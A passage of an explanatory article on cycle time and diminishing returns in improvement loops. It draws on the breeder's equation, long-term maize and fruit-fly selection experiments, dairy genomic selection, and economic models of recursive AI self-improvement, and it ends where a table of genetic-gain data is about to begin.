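# Cycle Time and Diminishing Returns in Improvement Loops: Breeding, Directed Evolution and Recursive AI Development

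## What sets the speed of an improvement loop

In an improvement loop, someone produces variants, tests them, keeps the better ones and starts again from those. Breeders do this with crops and livestock. Protein engineers do it with enzymes through a method called directed evolution, in which they mutate a gene, screen the resulting proteins and mutate the gene for the best one again. Researchers at AI companies try changes to how a model learns, keep those that raise its performance and build their next experiments on them.

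When the AI under improvement also does some or all of the improving, the loop is an instance of recursive self-improvement. Some authors keep that term for full automation. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses it more broadly, for cases where humans still do almost all the work as well as cases where AI does everything. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI.)

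Three features of an improvement loop can be measured: the gain per cycle, the cycle time, and the variation left to select from. The cycle time is how long one full pass takes, up to the point where its gain can help produce the next. The loop's speed is the gain per cycle divided by the cycle time, so a herd that improves by 2% every year outpaces one that improves by 10% every decade. The remaining variation determines how long that speed can last. Geneticists can estimate it from the resemblance between relatives. In research, the remaining variation is the ideas nobody has had yet, which can't be counted, so economists infer their scarcity from the effort the next gain takes.

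### The breeder's equation

Elements of the standard formula for breeding appear in Karl Pearson's writings of 1903, and Jay Lush popularised it in 1937, according to the textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean*. It predicts the effect of one generation of selection:

$$\text{response} = \text{heritability} \times \text{selection differential}$$

The response to selection is the change in the population's average after one generation. The selection differential is how far the chosen parents' average exceeds that of the population they came from. Heritability is the share of the variation between individuals that is additive genetic variance, the part that passes predictably from parent to offspring. Much of the rest comes from soil, feed, luck and the effects of gene combinations that sexual reproduction breaks up.

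In the chapter's example, a trait has an average of 30 and a heritability of 0.3, and a breeder picks five parents that score 45, 40, 35, 33 and 32. Their average is 37, so the selection differential is 7 and the expected response is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. If the best parent leaves one offspring and the two weakest leave five each, the differential weighted by offspring drops to 4.7 and the response to 1.41. A breeder who ignored fertility would therefore overestimate the gain by about half.

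A selection differential depends on both how strictly breeders select and how variable the population is. To measure strictness alone, breeders divide the differential by the trait's standard deviation, which gives the selection intensity. For a trait with a bell-shaped distribution, intensity depends only on the fraction of candidates kept. Walsh (2023), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, gives intensities of 0.80 for keeping the best half, 2.06 for the best 5% and 2.89 for the best 0.5%. Stricter selection therefore has diminishing returns. Keeping 5% instead of 50% multiplies the intensity by 2.6, but keeping 0.5% instead of 5% raises it by only 40%.

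With intensity in place, the response per generation becomes intensity × accuracy × additive genetic standard deviation. Accuracy is the correlation between a candidate's estimated and true genetic merit. If the breeder judges each animal only by its own performance, accuracy equals the square root of heritability; records from relatives can raise it. The additive genetic standard deviation is the square root of the additive genetic variance, and it measures how much usable variation the population holds. Dividing by time gives the yearly form:

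$$\text{response per year} = \frac{\text{intensity} \times \text{accuracy} \times \text{additive genetic standard deviation}}{\text{generation interval}}$$

The cycle time of breeding is called the generation interval, the average age of parents when their selected offspring are born. In plants, a cycle covers crossing parents, evaluating the progeny and selecting parents for the next crosses (*Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles*).

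Suppose a cattle breeder selects with an intensity of 2 and an accuracy of 0.8, the additive genetic standard deviation is 100 kg of milk, and the generation interval is eight years. The herd gains 2 × 0.8 × 100 / 8 = 20 kg a year. Halving the interval to four years doubles the gain to 40 kg a year. Halving the accuracy to 0.4 while keeping the eight-year interval cuts it to 10 kg. If the shorter interval requires the lower accuracy, the two changes cancel and the herd still gains 20 kg a year, in smaller and more frequent steps.

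Breeders face this trade-off when they consider a progeny test, which is a slow but accurate way to estimate an animal's merit from the performance of its offspring. For a trait with a heritability of 0.25, an animal's own record gives an accuracy of 0.5, and the formula in the textbook chapter gives 0.87 for a test on 45 half-sibling offspring. If waiting for the test doubles the generation interval and the selection intensity stays the same, the yearly response falls by 13%. For a trait with a heritability of only 0.04, the animal's own record has an accuracy of 0.2, and a test on 99 offspring raises it to 0.71. The same wait then increases the yearly response by 77%. Speed therefore matters most when a quick test is already fairly accurate, because accuracy cannot exceed 1 and this limits the gain from waiting for a better test.

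Adjusting one term also changes others. Breeding from younger animals shortens the interval, but, as Walsh notes, the breeder must then keep more newborns as replacements, which lowers intensity. *Enhancing Genetic Gain through Genomic Selection* notes that expensive tests have a similar effect in plant breeding, because they reduce the number of candidates a programme can afford.

These calculations describe a single generation, and extending them over many is risky. In an exercise from Walsh's lecture, a breeder keeps the best 5% of each generation for a trait with a heritability of 0.25. The average moves by half a standard deviation per generation, or five standard deviations in ten generations. In the original population, only about one individual in 3.5 million would be that extreme. The calculation assumes that the additive genetic variance stays constant, but selection gradually changes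 the frequencies of the underlying genes. According to the textbook chapter, these changes are extremely difficult to predict. Maize has been selected for oil and protein since 1896, which provides a long test of the constant-variance assumption.

The supply of new variation also depends on how the population reproduces. Selection among clones can give a larger response at first, since a clone passes on its whole genome, including the gene combinations that sex would break up. But it soon leaves only a few genotypes, and then mutation is the only source of new ones. When many genes affect a trait, sexual reproduction keeps producing new combinations for far longer by reshuffling those genes.

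### The research equation

Economists describe research with a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain growth in productivity. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, review the ways to fit it to data. In one common notation it reads:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, E^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

*A* is the level of the technology. For AI software, it can stand for efficiency, meaning the useful work a model does per unit of compute. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train models, run them or carry out experiments. The left-hand side is the rate at which *A* rises, *E* is research effort, and θ is a constant.

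The exponent λ (lambda) describes crowding among researchers who work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time on coordination.

The exponent β (beta) describes ideas becoming harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which turns the left-hand side into a percentage growth rate:

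$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, E^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

A research team of constant size produces constant percentage growth if β is zero, but its growth rate halves with each doubling of the technology if β is 1. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found that growth per researcher was falling in semiconductors, crops and medicine, which suggests that β is above zero. β is the closest equivalent in the economics of research to the loss of genetic variance in a breeding population, which also slows improvement.

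The two exponents combine into one number. Suppose effort grows at a steady percentage rate and the technology has settled into steady growth too. The right-hand side of the last equation must then stay constant, so *E* to the power λ must rise exactly as fast as *A* to the power β. In terms of growth rates, λ times the growth of effort equals β times the growth of technology. Rearranging gives the returns to research:

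$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of technology}}{\text{growth rate of effort}}$$

Under steady growth, cumulative effort rises at the same percentage rate as current effort. So r is also the number of times the technology doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, r is 2, and the technology doubles twice each time effort doubles. If β is 1.2 instead, r is 0.5, and effort must quadruple for the technology to double once.

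Estimating r from real records is much harder than this suggests. The analyst must decide what counts as effort, for example whether to include everyone in the field or only those at its frontier. Other inputs, such as compute for experiments, often grow at the same time. Erdil and colleagues report that in many cases no measure of effort explains the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

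### A fixed improver and an improving one

Selecting cows for higher milk yield does not make the breeder better at choosing the next bull. Breeders have improved their methods, through statistics and DNA tests for example, but better cows did not produce those advances. AI research may differ, since a better AI may also be better at AI research.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed every human in all intellectual activities would also be better than humans at designing machines, so it could design a machine better than itself. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

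A feedback loop alone does not guarantee that progress will accelerate. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out that progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the next doubling may need far more work. Their historical example is the human population, which grew faster as more people produced more food and thought of better ways to grow it. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion.

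The research equation shows where the line falls for AI. Assume that AI does all the research and that compute is fixed at an amount *C*. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort is no longer an outside quantity: *E* equals *C* × *A*. Substituting this into the research equation gives:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

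Dividing by *A* again shows that the percentage growth rate varies with *A* to the power λ − β. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows. Since r is λ/β, these cases correspond to r above 1, equal to 1 and below 1. Before that division, the exponent on *A* would have been 1 − β for a team of fixed ability, so the whole advantage of an improving improver is the λ added to that exponent.

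Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example with whole numbers in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In it, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. The speed of later doublings depends on how many more papers each one needs.

| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed if the number triples | Months | Papers needed if it rises by half | Months |
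|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas become harder to find in both cases. Where the number of papers triples, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, so each doubling takes longer and r is about 0.6. Where the number of papers rises by half, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so each doubling takes less time and r is about 1.7. Taken literally, the second case implies infinitely many doublings within eight months, which is physically impossible.

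Ord's paper uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, rather than for λ/β. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is above β, but their values differ. The fast case in the table has an r of 1.7 as λ/β and 1.4 in Ord's notation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) states the condition more generally. If a 1% improvement in the technology raises the pace of improvement by more than 1%, counting every route by which one affects the other, the result is self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips.

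Their version also shows more clearly how Good's conclusion could fail. AI researchers may need more experiments than a fixed amount of compute allows, or human judgement at some step, in which case extra AI labour adds less and less. Even without such bottlenecks the outcome is uncertain, because some published estimates of r for AI software are above 1 and others are below it. The equation treats progress as continuous and so leaves out cycle time. Ord argues that this makes singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, look easier to achieve than it is.

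### Diminishing returns and plateaus

Returns diminish when each further gain is smaller, or requires more resources, than the last. A plateau is a level at which further cycles bring no measurable gain. Diminishing returns do not imply a plateau. A loop that adds 1 unit in its first cycle, 1/2 in its second, 1/3 in its third, and so on has diminishing returns but no ceiling. Its total passes 7 after a thousand cycles and 14 after a million. If the gains were instead 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on, the total would never exceed 2. The two loops have identical records after two cycles, and with noisy measurements they might look alike for several more.

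A loop with an r below 1 is of the first kind. In the table's slow case, successive doublings take 2, 3, 4.5 and then 6.75 months, but they never stop. A true plateau requires another cause, such as a physical limit or a population with no useful variation left. A loop with an r above 1 can still plateau later. Davidson and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 as any such system nears its limits, so that acceleration is only the lower part of an S-shaped curve.

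Whether returns appear to diminish also depends on the unit. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the usual rating of playing strength. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same record is exponential growth when measured as the odds of beating a fixed opponent, as Ord notes in the Forethought paper. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing the unit in which exponential growth in effort eventually produces exponential growth in the technology. A plateau depends less on this choice, since a flat record stays flat in any unit. The exception is a test with a maximum score, where results stop rising once candidates reach it, even if they are still improving.

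## Maize selected for oil and protein since 1896

In 1896 C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois began selecting maize for the chemical composition of its kernels. *Maize selection passes the century mark* (2004) described the project as the longest continuous genetics experiment in higher plants. Hopkins started with a single variety, Burr's White, whose kernels averaged 4.70% oil and 10.92% protein. He founded four lines from it: high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein.

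Each cycle takes one growing season. The breeders analyse kernels from individual ears, keep about one ear in five and sow its seed. They analysed 120 ears per line until the 28th generation and 60 after that, so they kept about 24 and later 12 (Leng 1961, *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize*). By 2005 the high-oil line had completed 106 generations (Dudley 2007, *From Means to QTL*). Because the cycle time and the fraction kept hardly changed, any change in the speed of improvement must come mainly from the variation among ears, its heritability or the growing conditions.

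After 48 generations, the breeders also began selecting a branch of each line in the opposite direction, for example for low oil in the high-oil line. They wanted to know whether the lines had run out of genetic variation, in which case the reversed branches would not respond. Seven generations later, they switched part of the reversed high-oil branch back to selection for high oil, which brought the number of lines to nine.

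### Gains over a hundred generations

Weather and soil affect oil and protein, so a single year's results can be misleading. Except for the starting values, each average below covers three successive generations. The averages for generations 48 to 50 come from a series of newsletter notes titled *Illinois chemical strains*, the last of them by Leng and Woodworth, and those for generations 59 to 61 come from Leng's paper. The last column uses trials reported by Dudley, in which researchers grew seed from different generations side by side.

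| Line | 1896 | Generations 48–50 | Generations 59–61 | Change per generation, 0 to 49 | Change per generation, 49 to 60 | Change per generation in trials, about 65 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High oil | 4.70% | 14.35% | 14.83% | +0.20 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Low oil | 4.70% | 0.94% | 0.77% | −0.08 | −0.02 | none after generation 76 |
| High protein | 10.92% | 19.28% | 22.84% | +0.17 | +0.32 | +0.13 |
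| Low protein | 10.92% | 5.17% | 4.96% | −0.12 | −0.02 | none after generation 76 |

In the side-by-side trials, oil content in the high-oil line rose from 16.1% at generation 65 to 22.4% at generation 100, a gain of 6.3 percentage points. Protein content in the high-protein line rose from 22.8% at generation 67 to 26.9% at generation 99, a gain of 4.1 percentage points.

Dudley breaks down the first 50 generations further, using the gap between each high line and its low counterpart. The oil gap widened by 0.47 points a generation over the first ten generations, 0.20 from the 10th to the 28th, and 0.27 from the 28th to the 50th. The protein gap widened by 0.56, 0.14 and 0.29 points a generation over the same periods. Progress was fastest in the first ten generations, slowed until the 28th, and then partly recovered.

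The high-oil line is the clearest case of sustained response. Its oil content rose by about 0.22 percentage points per generation in the first nine generations and 0.16 per generation from the 59th to the 100th. The absolute gain declined modestly, but as a share of the line's average oil content it fell steeply, from nearly 5% per generation to less than 1%.

The line's gain per generation fell modestly, from 0.22 to 0.16 points, but its heritability fell much more. Dudley reports that realised heritability, the response per unit of selection differential, dropped from 0.50 in the first nine generations to 0.08 in generations 59 to 88. By the breeder's equation, the earlier gain required a selection differential of about 0.44 points and the later gain about 2 points. The selected ears must therefore have exceeded the average by over four times as much as before, although the breeders were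 no stricter. A larger spread among ears made up for most of the fall in heritability, which fits an observation from generation 28 that ears of the high lines already varied more in absolute terms than at the start.

Selection for oil and protein also reduced the starch in the kernel. Between generations 65 and 100 of the high-oil line, starch fell from 43.5% to 33.6%. In the high-protein line, it fell from 32.7% to 23.4% over almost the same period.

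### Why the low lines stopped

Oil content cannot fall below zero, and the low-oil line came close to that limit. According to a Macmillan biology textbook, the breeders stopped selecting in that line when they could no longer measure the oil accurately.

Leng had predicted a limit by separately considering the size of the germ, the oil-rich embryo of the kernel, and the percentage of oil within it. In the low-oil line, the germ shrank to between 7.0% and 7.5% of the kernel's weight in only six generations, then almost stopped shrinking. After that, nearly all the response came from oil within the germ, which fell from 30% at generation 6 to 15% at generation 40. Leng thought a maize embryo could survive with 4% to 5% oil, which would put the minimum for the whole kernel at 0.4% or 0.5%. He expected the line to take at least another 10 to 20 years to reach that minimum, and it stopped responding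 to selection about 15 generations later.

As oil content approaches zero, the ears also become too similar for selection to have much effect. In generations 59 to 88, realised heritability was 0.08 in both the low-oil and high-oil lines. But ears in the low-oil line all contained less than 1% oil, so they differed by less than 1 percentage point and the selection differential was tiny. Breeders had found significant genetic variance in all four lines at generation 65, and the reversed branch of the low-oil line kept gaining oil up to generation 100, so the plateau cannot be due only to a lack of genes for higher or lower oil.

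A lower limit of zero is a less convincing explanation for the low-protein line, which still contained 4.4% protein at generation 70. A viable kernel presumably needs some protein, but Leng found no satisfactory way to divide protein content into parts and had no basis for estimating the minimum. The branch of this line that was switched to selection for high protein also kept responding, so this line too retained variation that could raise protein.

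### Forecasts that failed

After 10, 28 and 50 generations, researchers forecast the future of all four lines. Leng compared these 12 forecasts with what happened and found at least nine seriously wrong.

East made the first forecast by fitting curves to ten generations of data. The curves showed rapid gains followed by slower ones, and East concluded that all four lines would soon level off. Only the low-protein line leveled off, and the high-oil line gained more between the 10th and 28th generations than in the first ten. After 28 generations, another researcher, Winter, expected the high lines to keep rising and the low lines to stop falling. The high-protein line then stalled from about the 38th generation to the 50th, while the low-protein line began to fall again after some 20 flat generations.

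Expectations had changed by generation 50, when Woodworth and colleagues forecast further progress for high oil and low protein, but none for low oil or high protein. All four forecasts failed within ten generations. The high-oil line gained 0.53 points instead of the expected 1.80, and the high-protein line gained 3.34 instead of none. Part of the high-protein gain may have come from nitrogen fertiliser, which the breeders added in generation 53. Dudley reports that the line's response to selection then rose from 0.14 to 0.26 points a generation. The extra nitrogen presumably let plants with genes for high protein express them, so the breeders could identify those plants.

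Leng also used the breeder's equation, with each decade's realised heritability, to predict the next ten generations. Of 24 predictions, 14 were significantly too high, 5 significantly too low and 5 reasonably accurate. Splitting oil content into its parts worked better. Using data up to generation 40, this method gave 14.9% oil for the high-oil line at generation 60, against an actual 14.8%, whereas the equation gave 17.2%. However, Leng made that calculation after the result was known, so it is weaker evidence than a true forecast. For future generations, Leng expected the high-oil line to gain about 1 percentage point per ten generations, but it gained 1.8 in the later trials.

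### Robertson's limit

Leng's comparison shows that short-term trends predict long-term results poorly. In 1960 the geneticist Alan Robertson instead derived a limit on the response to selection from the size of the population.

A small population loses genetic variation even if nobody selects, because some versions of a gene fail to reach the next generation by chance. The rate of loss depends on the effective population size, *N*, which is the size of an idealised population that would lose variation by chance as fast as the real one. About 1/(2*N*) of the remaining additive genetic variance disappears each generation. If selection on each individual gene is weak, the response to selection shrinks at the same rate. Writing R₁ for the first generation's response, the total response is:

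$$R_1\left[1+\left(1-\frac{1}{2N}\right)+\left(1-\frac{1}{2N}\right)^2+\dots\right]=2N R_1$$

The total response is therefore at most about 2*N* times the first generation's response. Half of it occurs in about the first 1.4*N* generations, by which time the variance has halved.

Suppose *N* is 10 and the first generation gains 1 unit. Each later generation then gains 5% less than the one before. The total gain is 8 units after ten generations, passes 10 in the 14th, reaches 15.7 by the 30th and approaches a limit of 20. With an *N* of 100 and the same first step, the limit would be 200 units, and the population would get halfway there after about 140 generations.

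*Limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse* sets out the conditions for these results. The genes' effects must add up, and the population must not lose alternative gene versions too quickly. Strong selection on individual genes makes the favoured versions universal sooner, and the response usually ends earlier. Dominance, where one copy of a gene can mask another, may raise the total response well above 2*N* times the first response. For rare recessive genes, which need two copies to show their effect, the halfway point can take up to 2*N* generations.

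The Illinois experiment allows a rough test of Robertson's limit. Dudley reports inbreeding coefficients above 0.8 in all four original lines by generation 70, so chance should have removed over 80% of the original variation. An effective population size of about 22 would produce that loss. With an initial gain of 0.22 percentage points a generation, the limit for the high-oil line is 2 × 22 × 0.22, or about 10 points, which would put its ceiling near 14.5% oil. But the line had reached 22.4% by generation 100 and was still rising, and its genetic variance for oil did not differ significantly between generations 69 and 98.

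### Where the extra variation came from

Part of the answer is that many genes affect oil content. In a study published in 2004, researchers crossed the high- and low-oil lines of generation 70 and let the descendants mate at random for ten generations, which separated genes that lay close together. They then looked for associations between oil content and 479 genetic markers in 500 families. At least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference between the lines, and none accounted for more than 2% of it, according to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*. For two lines about 16 points apart, that is roughly 0.3 points of oil per region. The detected regions explained only about half of the genetic variance, so more genes are probably involved. Dudley adds that the number of regions detected depends heavily on how many markers and families a study uses.

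If many genes each have a small effect, selection changes the frequency of each gene's versions slowly, so the variation lasts longer. Dudley also estimates that the versions favouring high oil made up about 20% to 25% of the gene copies in Burr's White. A gene contributes most additive variance when its two versions are equally common, so selection for a rare version can increase the variance before using it up. The total response can therefore exceed a limit based on the first few generations.

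Interactions between genes may have added more variation. A gene with little effect in one genetic background can have a large effect in another, so selection that changes the background can expose new variation. Dudley finds signs of such interactions in crosses between the Illinois lines. The offspring had less oil than the average of their parents in several crosses and more in others, which is hard to explain if each gene acts independently.

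New mutations are another possible source, and Robertson's calculation leaves them out. Hill (1982), in *Predictions of response to artificial selection from new mutations*, worked out their contribution. Let *i* be the selection intensity, V the genetic variance that mutation adds each generation and σ the standard deviation of the trait. The response from new mutations eventually settles at:

$$\text{response per generation}=\frac{2N\,i\,V}{\sigma}$$

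This assumes that mutations raise the trait as often as they lower it. Reaching that rate takes time, because a new mutation begins as a single copy and is usually lost before it can spread. Hill concludes that mutations have little influence for about 20 generations but may then contribute substantially. In one of his examples, an experiment on genetically uniform fruit flies with an effective population size of about 140, selection on new mutations should have changed the number of bristles by 0.0014 in the first generation, too little to measure. The predicted change eventually rose to 0.20 bristles a generation.

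Population size therefore determines whether a line appears to reach a plateau. In one of Hill's scenarios, mutation adds 0.2% of the original additive genetic variance each generation. At an effective population size of 10, the response to selection from mutation eventually reaches only 4% of the first generation's response, which measurement error can easily hide. At a size of 100 it reaches 40%, enough for obvious progress after the original variation is gone.

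Hill's main evidence comes from flies that Yoo selected for bristle number for up to 89 generations, with 50 pairs of parents. Mutation should have added about 0.4 bristles a generation, and the lines gained about 0.3 a generation between generations 50 and 80. No line reached a plateau until about generation 80, when some appeared to stop gaining bristles. Hill suggests that plateaus may occur despite mutation because useful mutations run out or reduce fertility, the trait approaches a physical limit, or progress is too slow to detect.

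Mutation alone looks too weak to explain the long response in Illinois maize. With Hill's 0.2% figure for mutation and an effective size of 22, it would eventually add about 0.02 points of oil a generation, an eighth of the high-oil line's later rate. The 0.2% comes from fly bristles, almost the only trait for which Hill had data, so mutation could matter more in maize. Dudley thinks the large number of genes is enough in principle to explain the response, though interactions are probably important too.

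### Fruit flies in small and large populations

The Illinois maize experiment has been run only once, but researchers can select several fly populations at once and vary their size. Hill discusses a test of Robertson's theory in which researchers selected flies for bristle number over 50 generations, keeping 10, 20 or 40 pairs of parents and selecting the top 10%, 20% or 40%. Total response generally rose with the product of effective population size and selection intensity, as Robertson predicted. When the researchers shrank some populations after 16 generations without changing the selection intensity, those populations immediately fell behind the ones they came from and gained much less in total.

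The details fitted Robertson's prediction less well. Populations under the same treatment often behaved differently, especially smaller ones, and many improved in irregular waves. A few genes with large effects seemed to produce much of the response, but the simple form of Robertson's limit assumes weak selection on each gene. The experiment therefore supports the advantage of larger populations more strongly than the exact limit.

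Kenneth Weber used much larger populations in *Large Genetic Change at Small Fitness Cost in Large Populations* (1996). He selected the fastest flies in a wind tunnel, keeping 4.5% on average, in two populations with effective sizes of 500 to 1,000. Over 100 generations, the mean apparent flying speed rose from about 2 to 170 cm per second. The gains became smaller but did not stop. In generations 50 and 85, the selected flies competed about as well as unselected ones. Branches in which Weber stopped selecting kept nearly all of their speed.

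At an effective size of 500, chance would remove only about 10% of the variation in 100 generations, and Robertson's halfway point would lie near generation 700. As the theory predicts, there was no plateau. The slowdown needs another explanation, such as selection using up the most helpful genes, or a limit on what flies can do in a tunnel. Because Weber did not run small populations alongside the large ones, the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from population size.

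Much of the improvement may have been in behaviour that suited the test rather than in the flies' capacity for speed. Walker, Simons and Weber, in *Selection for increased flight performance in Drosophila melanogaster*, report an apparent speed above 220 cm per second after 300 generations. The gain since the 100th generation was roughly 0.25 cm per second per generation, compared with 1.7 before. Yet in still air the selected flies had no higher top speed than the controls. They did fly faster on average and more often horizontally, as Marden, Wolf and Weber also found in part in *Aerial performance of Drosophila melanogaster from populations selected for upwind flight ability*. Walker and colleagues suggest that selection made the flies more attracted to the light at the end of the tunnel and less inclined to crouch when the wind blew.

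### Early gain against total gain

A breeder who keeps only a few top candidates makes a large initial gain but leaves a small population, which loses genetic variation quickly. *Models of long term artificial selection in finite population* describes this as a conflict between short-term and long-term response. The table uses Robertson's formula to quantify this conflict for a breeder who tests 100 candidates each generation, assuming that the effective population size equals the number kept and that there is no new mutation. Cumulative gain is in multiples of accuracy × the initial additive genetic standard deviation.

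| Candidates kept | First generation | After 10 generations | After 50 | After 200 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.06 | 13.4 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| 20 | 1.40 | 12.5 | 40.2 | 55.6 | 56 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 7.6 | 31.6 | 69.3 | 80 |

Keeping five candidates gives the fastest start, but keeping 20 overtakes it by the 13th generation. Keeping 50 takes the lead only after just over 100 generations. In this simplified model, the Illinois practice of keeping a fifth is close to the best of the three choices for a century-long experiment.

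*Long-term Response* uses Robertson's bound to show that, with a fixed number of candidates, the limit is highest when the breeder keeps half. Keeping more would preserve more variation but make too little use of it. Hill finds that keeping half also maximizes the eventual response from new mutations, unless those mutations also tend to harm fitness, in which case stricter selection is better.

The best proportion to keep depends on how long the programme will run and how many candidates it can test. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) points out that in a large population, breeders can keep fewer than half the candidates without reducing the final limit very much. In his wind-tunnel experiment, Weber selected more strictly than the Illinois breeders, keeping fewer than one fly in twenty, but he tested so many flies that the effective population size stayed at 500 or more.

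## Dairy cattle after genomic selection

Unlike the Illinois maize breeders, who kept the same cycle time for more than a century, dairy breeders shortened theirs abruptly. In January 2009 the US Department of Agriculture began publishing official genetic evaluations that used DNA, and within about seven years the bulls that fathered the next breeding bulls were less than half as old as before. Records on millions of animals from before and after the change show how much the shorter cycle helped and what drawbacks it had.

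### From progeny tests to DNA

A bull gives no milk, so breeders cannot judge its merit for milk production from its own performance. For decades they relied on progeny tests. At about one year old, a bull supplied semen for cows in many herds. Its daughters were born nine months later and began to give milk only after they calved at about two years of age. *Genomic Selection in Dairy Cattle* (Wiggans, Cole and colleagues, 2016) reports that bulls were at least five years old before their owners could market semen based on the results.

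Waiting for a progeny test gave breeders an accurate estimate of a bull's genetic merit. *Designing dairy cattle breeding schemes under genomic selection* (Pryce and Daetwyler, 2011) reports that a typical test covers more than 80 daughters and has a reliability of 80% to 90%. Reliability is the square of accuracy, so the accuracy is about 0.89 to 0.95. Without a test, breeders had only the average of the parents' estimated merit, which is the same for all full brothers even though each inherits a different random half of each parent's genes.

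Breeders use genomic selection to predict a calf's merit from its DNA. They start with a reference population, a set of animals with both DNA and performance records. The US programme developed its method on more than 5,000 progeny-tested Holstein bulls. A DNA chip that went on sale in December 2007 could read 54,001 markers, places in the genome where a single letter of DNA differs between animals. Most markers do not affect milk themselves, but each is usually inherited together with the genes near it.

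The next step is to estimate the marker effects. An animal carries zero, one or two copies of a given version of each marker. A statistical model relates these counts to the reference animals' evaluations and estimates how much one extra copy adds to each trait.

A laboratory then reads the markers of a newborn calf from a sample of hair or tissue, and the calf's predicted merit is the sum of its marker effects:

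$$\text{predicted merit}=\sum_j x_j a_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the number of copies the calf carries at marker *j*, and $a_j$ is the effect of one copy. Suppose there are three markers, with effects of +30, −10 and +5 kg of milk. A calf with two copies at the first, one at the second and none at the third would have a predicted merit of 60 − 10 + 0 = 50 kg. A full brother with 0, 1 and 2 copies would have a predicted merit of 0 − 10 + 10 = 0 kg. US evaluations in 2016 used 60,671 markers and added pedigree information that the markers do not capture.

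Wiggans and colleagues compared predictions for young Holstein bulls from August 2011 with their daughters' performance up to December 2014. For milk yield, the DNA-based predictions explained 57% of the variation in daughters' performance, compared with 28% for parent averages. For daughter pregnancy rate, a measure of how readily a bull's daughters conceive, the figures were 30% and 17%. The reliability of the milk prediction, the usual measure, was 72.5%, equivalent to an accuracy of 0.85. A calf's DNA was therefore much more informative than its parents' records, though still less informative than a progeny test.

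### A doubled rate of gain

In 2006 the geneticist L. R. Schaeffer calculated what would happen if breeders stopped waiting for progeny tests. As Pryce and Daetwyler recount, Schaeffer assumed an accuracy of 0.75 for DNA predictions, kept selection intensity unchanged and cut the generation interval for bulls from 6–6.5 years to 1.75. Under these assumptions, the yearly response to selection would rise by a factor of 2.17, and the cost of proving bulls would fall by 92%.

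The generation interval fell steeply among US Holsteins. The average age of the sires of bulls dropped from about 7 years to 2.5, and that of the dams of bulls from about 4 to 2.5, according to *Genomic Selection Has Changed Dairy Sire Selection*. Over the same period, yearly genetic gain rose by 50% to 100% for milk, fat and protein yield, and three- to fourfold for fertility, length of productive life and udder health. The last three traits have low heritability, so records on a few relatives give little information about an animal's genes, and a prediction that pools data from thousands of animals adds more. The multiples are also large because earlier yearly gains in these traits were close to zero.

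Breeders combine such traits in an index called net merit, which estimates an animal's genetic effect on lifetime profit in dollars. Wiggans and colleagues found that average net merit among Holstein bulls entering service rose by about $19 a year in the early 2000s, $48 in the late 2000s and $85 in the first half of the 2010s. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), which now runs the US evaluations, gives similar figures for a longer period in *The Effect of Genomics*, with gains of $40.33 a year from 2005 to 2010 and $79.20 from 2016 to 2020. Revisions of the index may explain the slight differences.

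The faster rate has therefore lasted at least into the early 2020s. Cole's 2025 conference paper, *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement*, reports that the rate of gain in Holstein bulls has almost doubled for protein and risen by about half for fat. Its net-merit trend includes animals born up to 2022 and shows no sign of a second jump after the first. The size of the first jump depends on the period chosen for comparison. According to CDCB's *Impact on U.S. Dairy*, genetic improvement added 218 pounds of fat and protein per cow in the 2010s, compared with 103 pounds in the 2000s and 129 pounds in the 1980s. The increase in the 2010s was thus about 70% larger than in the 1980s, the best earlier decade.

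### Separating the interval from the rest

The shorter interval accounts for only part of the speed-up, because other terms of the breeder's equation changed too. To measure the combined effect, geneticists calculate a selection differential and a generation interval for each of four groups of parents: sires of bulls, sires of cows, dams of bulls and dams of cows. They then divide the sum of the differentials by the sum of the intervals.

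*Impact of Genomic Selection on Genetic Gain of Net Merit* (Ruiz-López, García-Ruiz and colleagues, 2018) gives both quantities for three US breeds, so the gain can be split between them. The last two columns of the table compare animals born in 2011–2016 with those born in 2006–2010. Multiplying these two columns gives the total speed-up.

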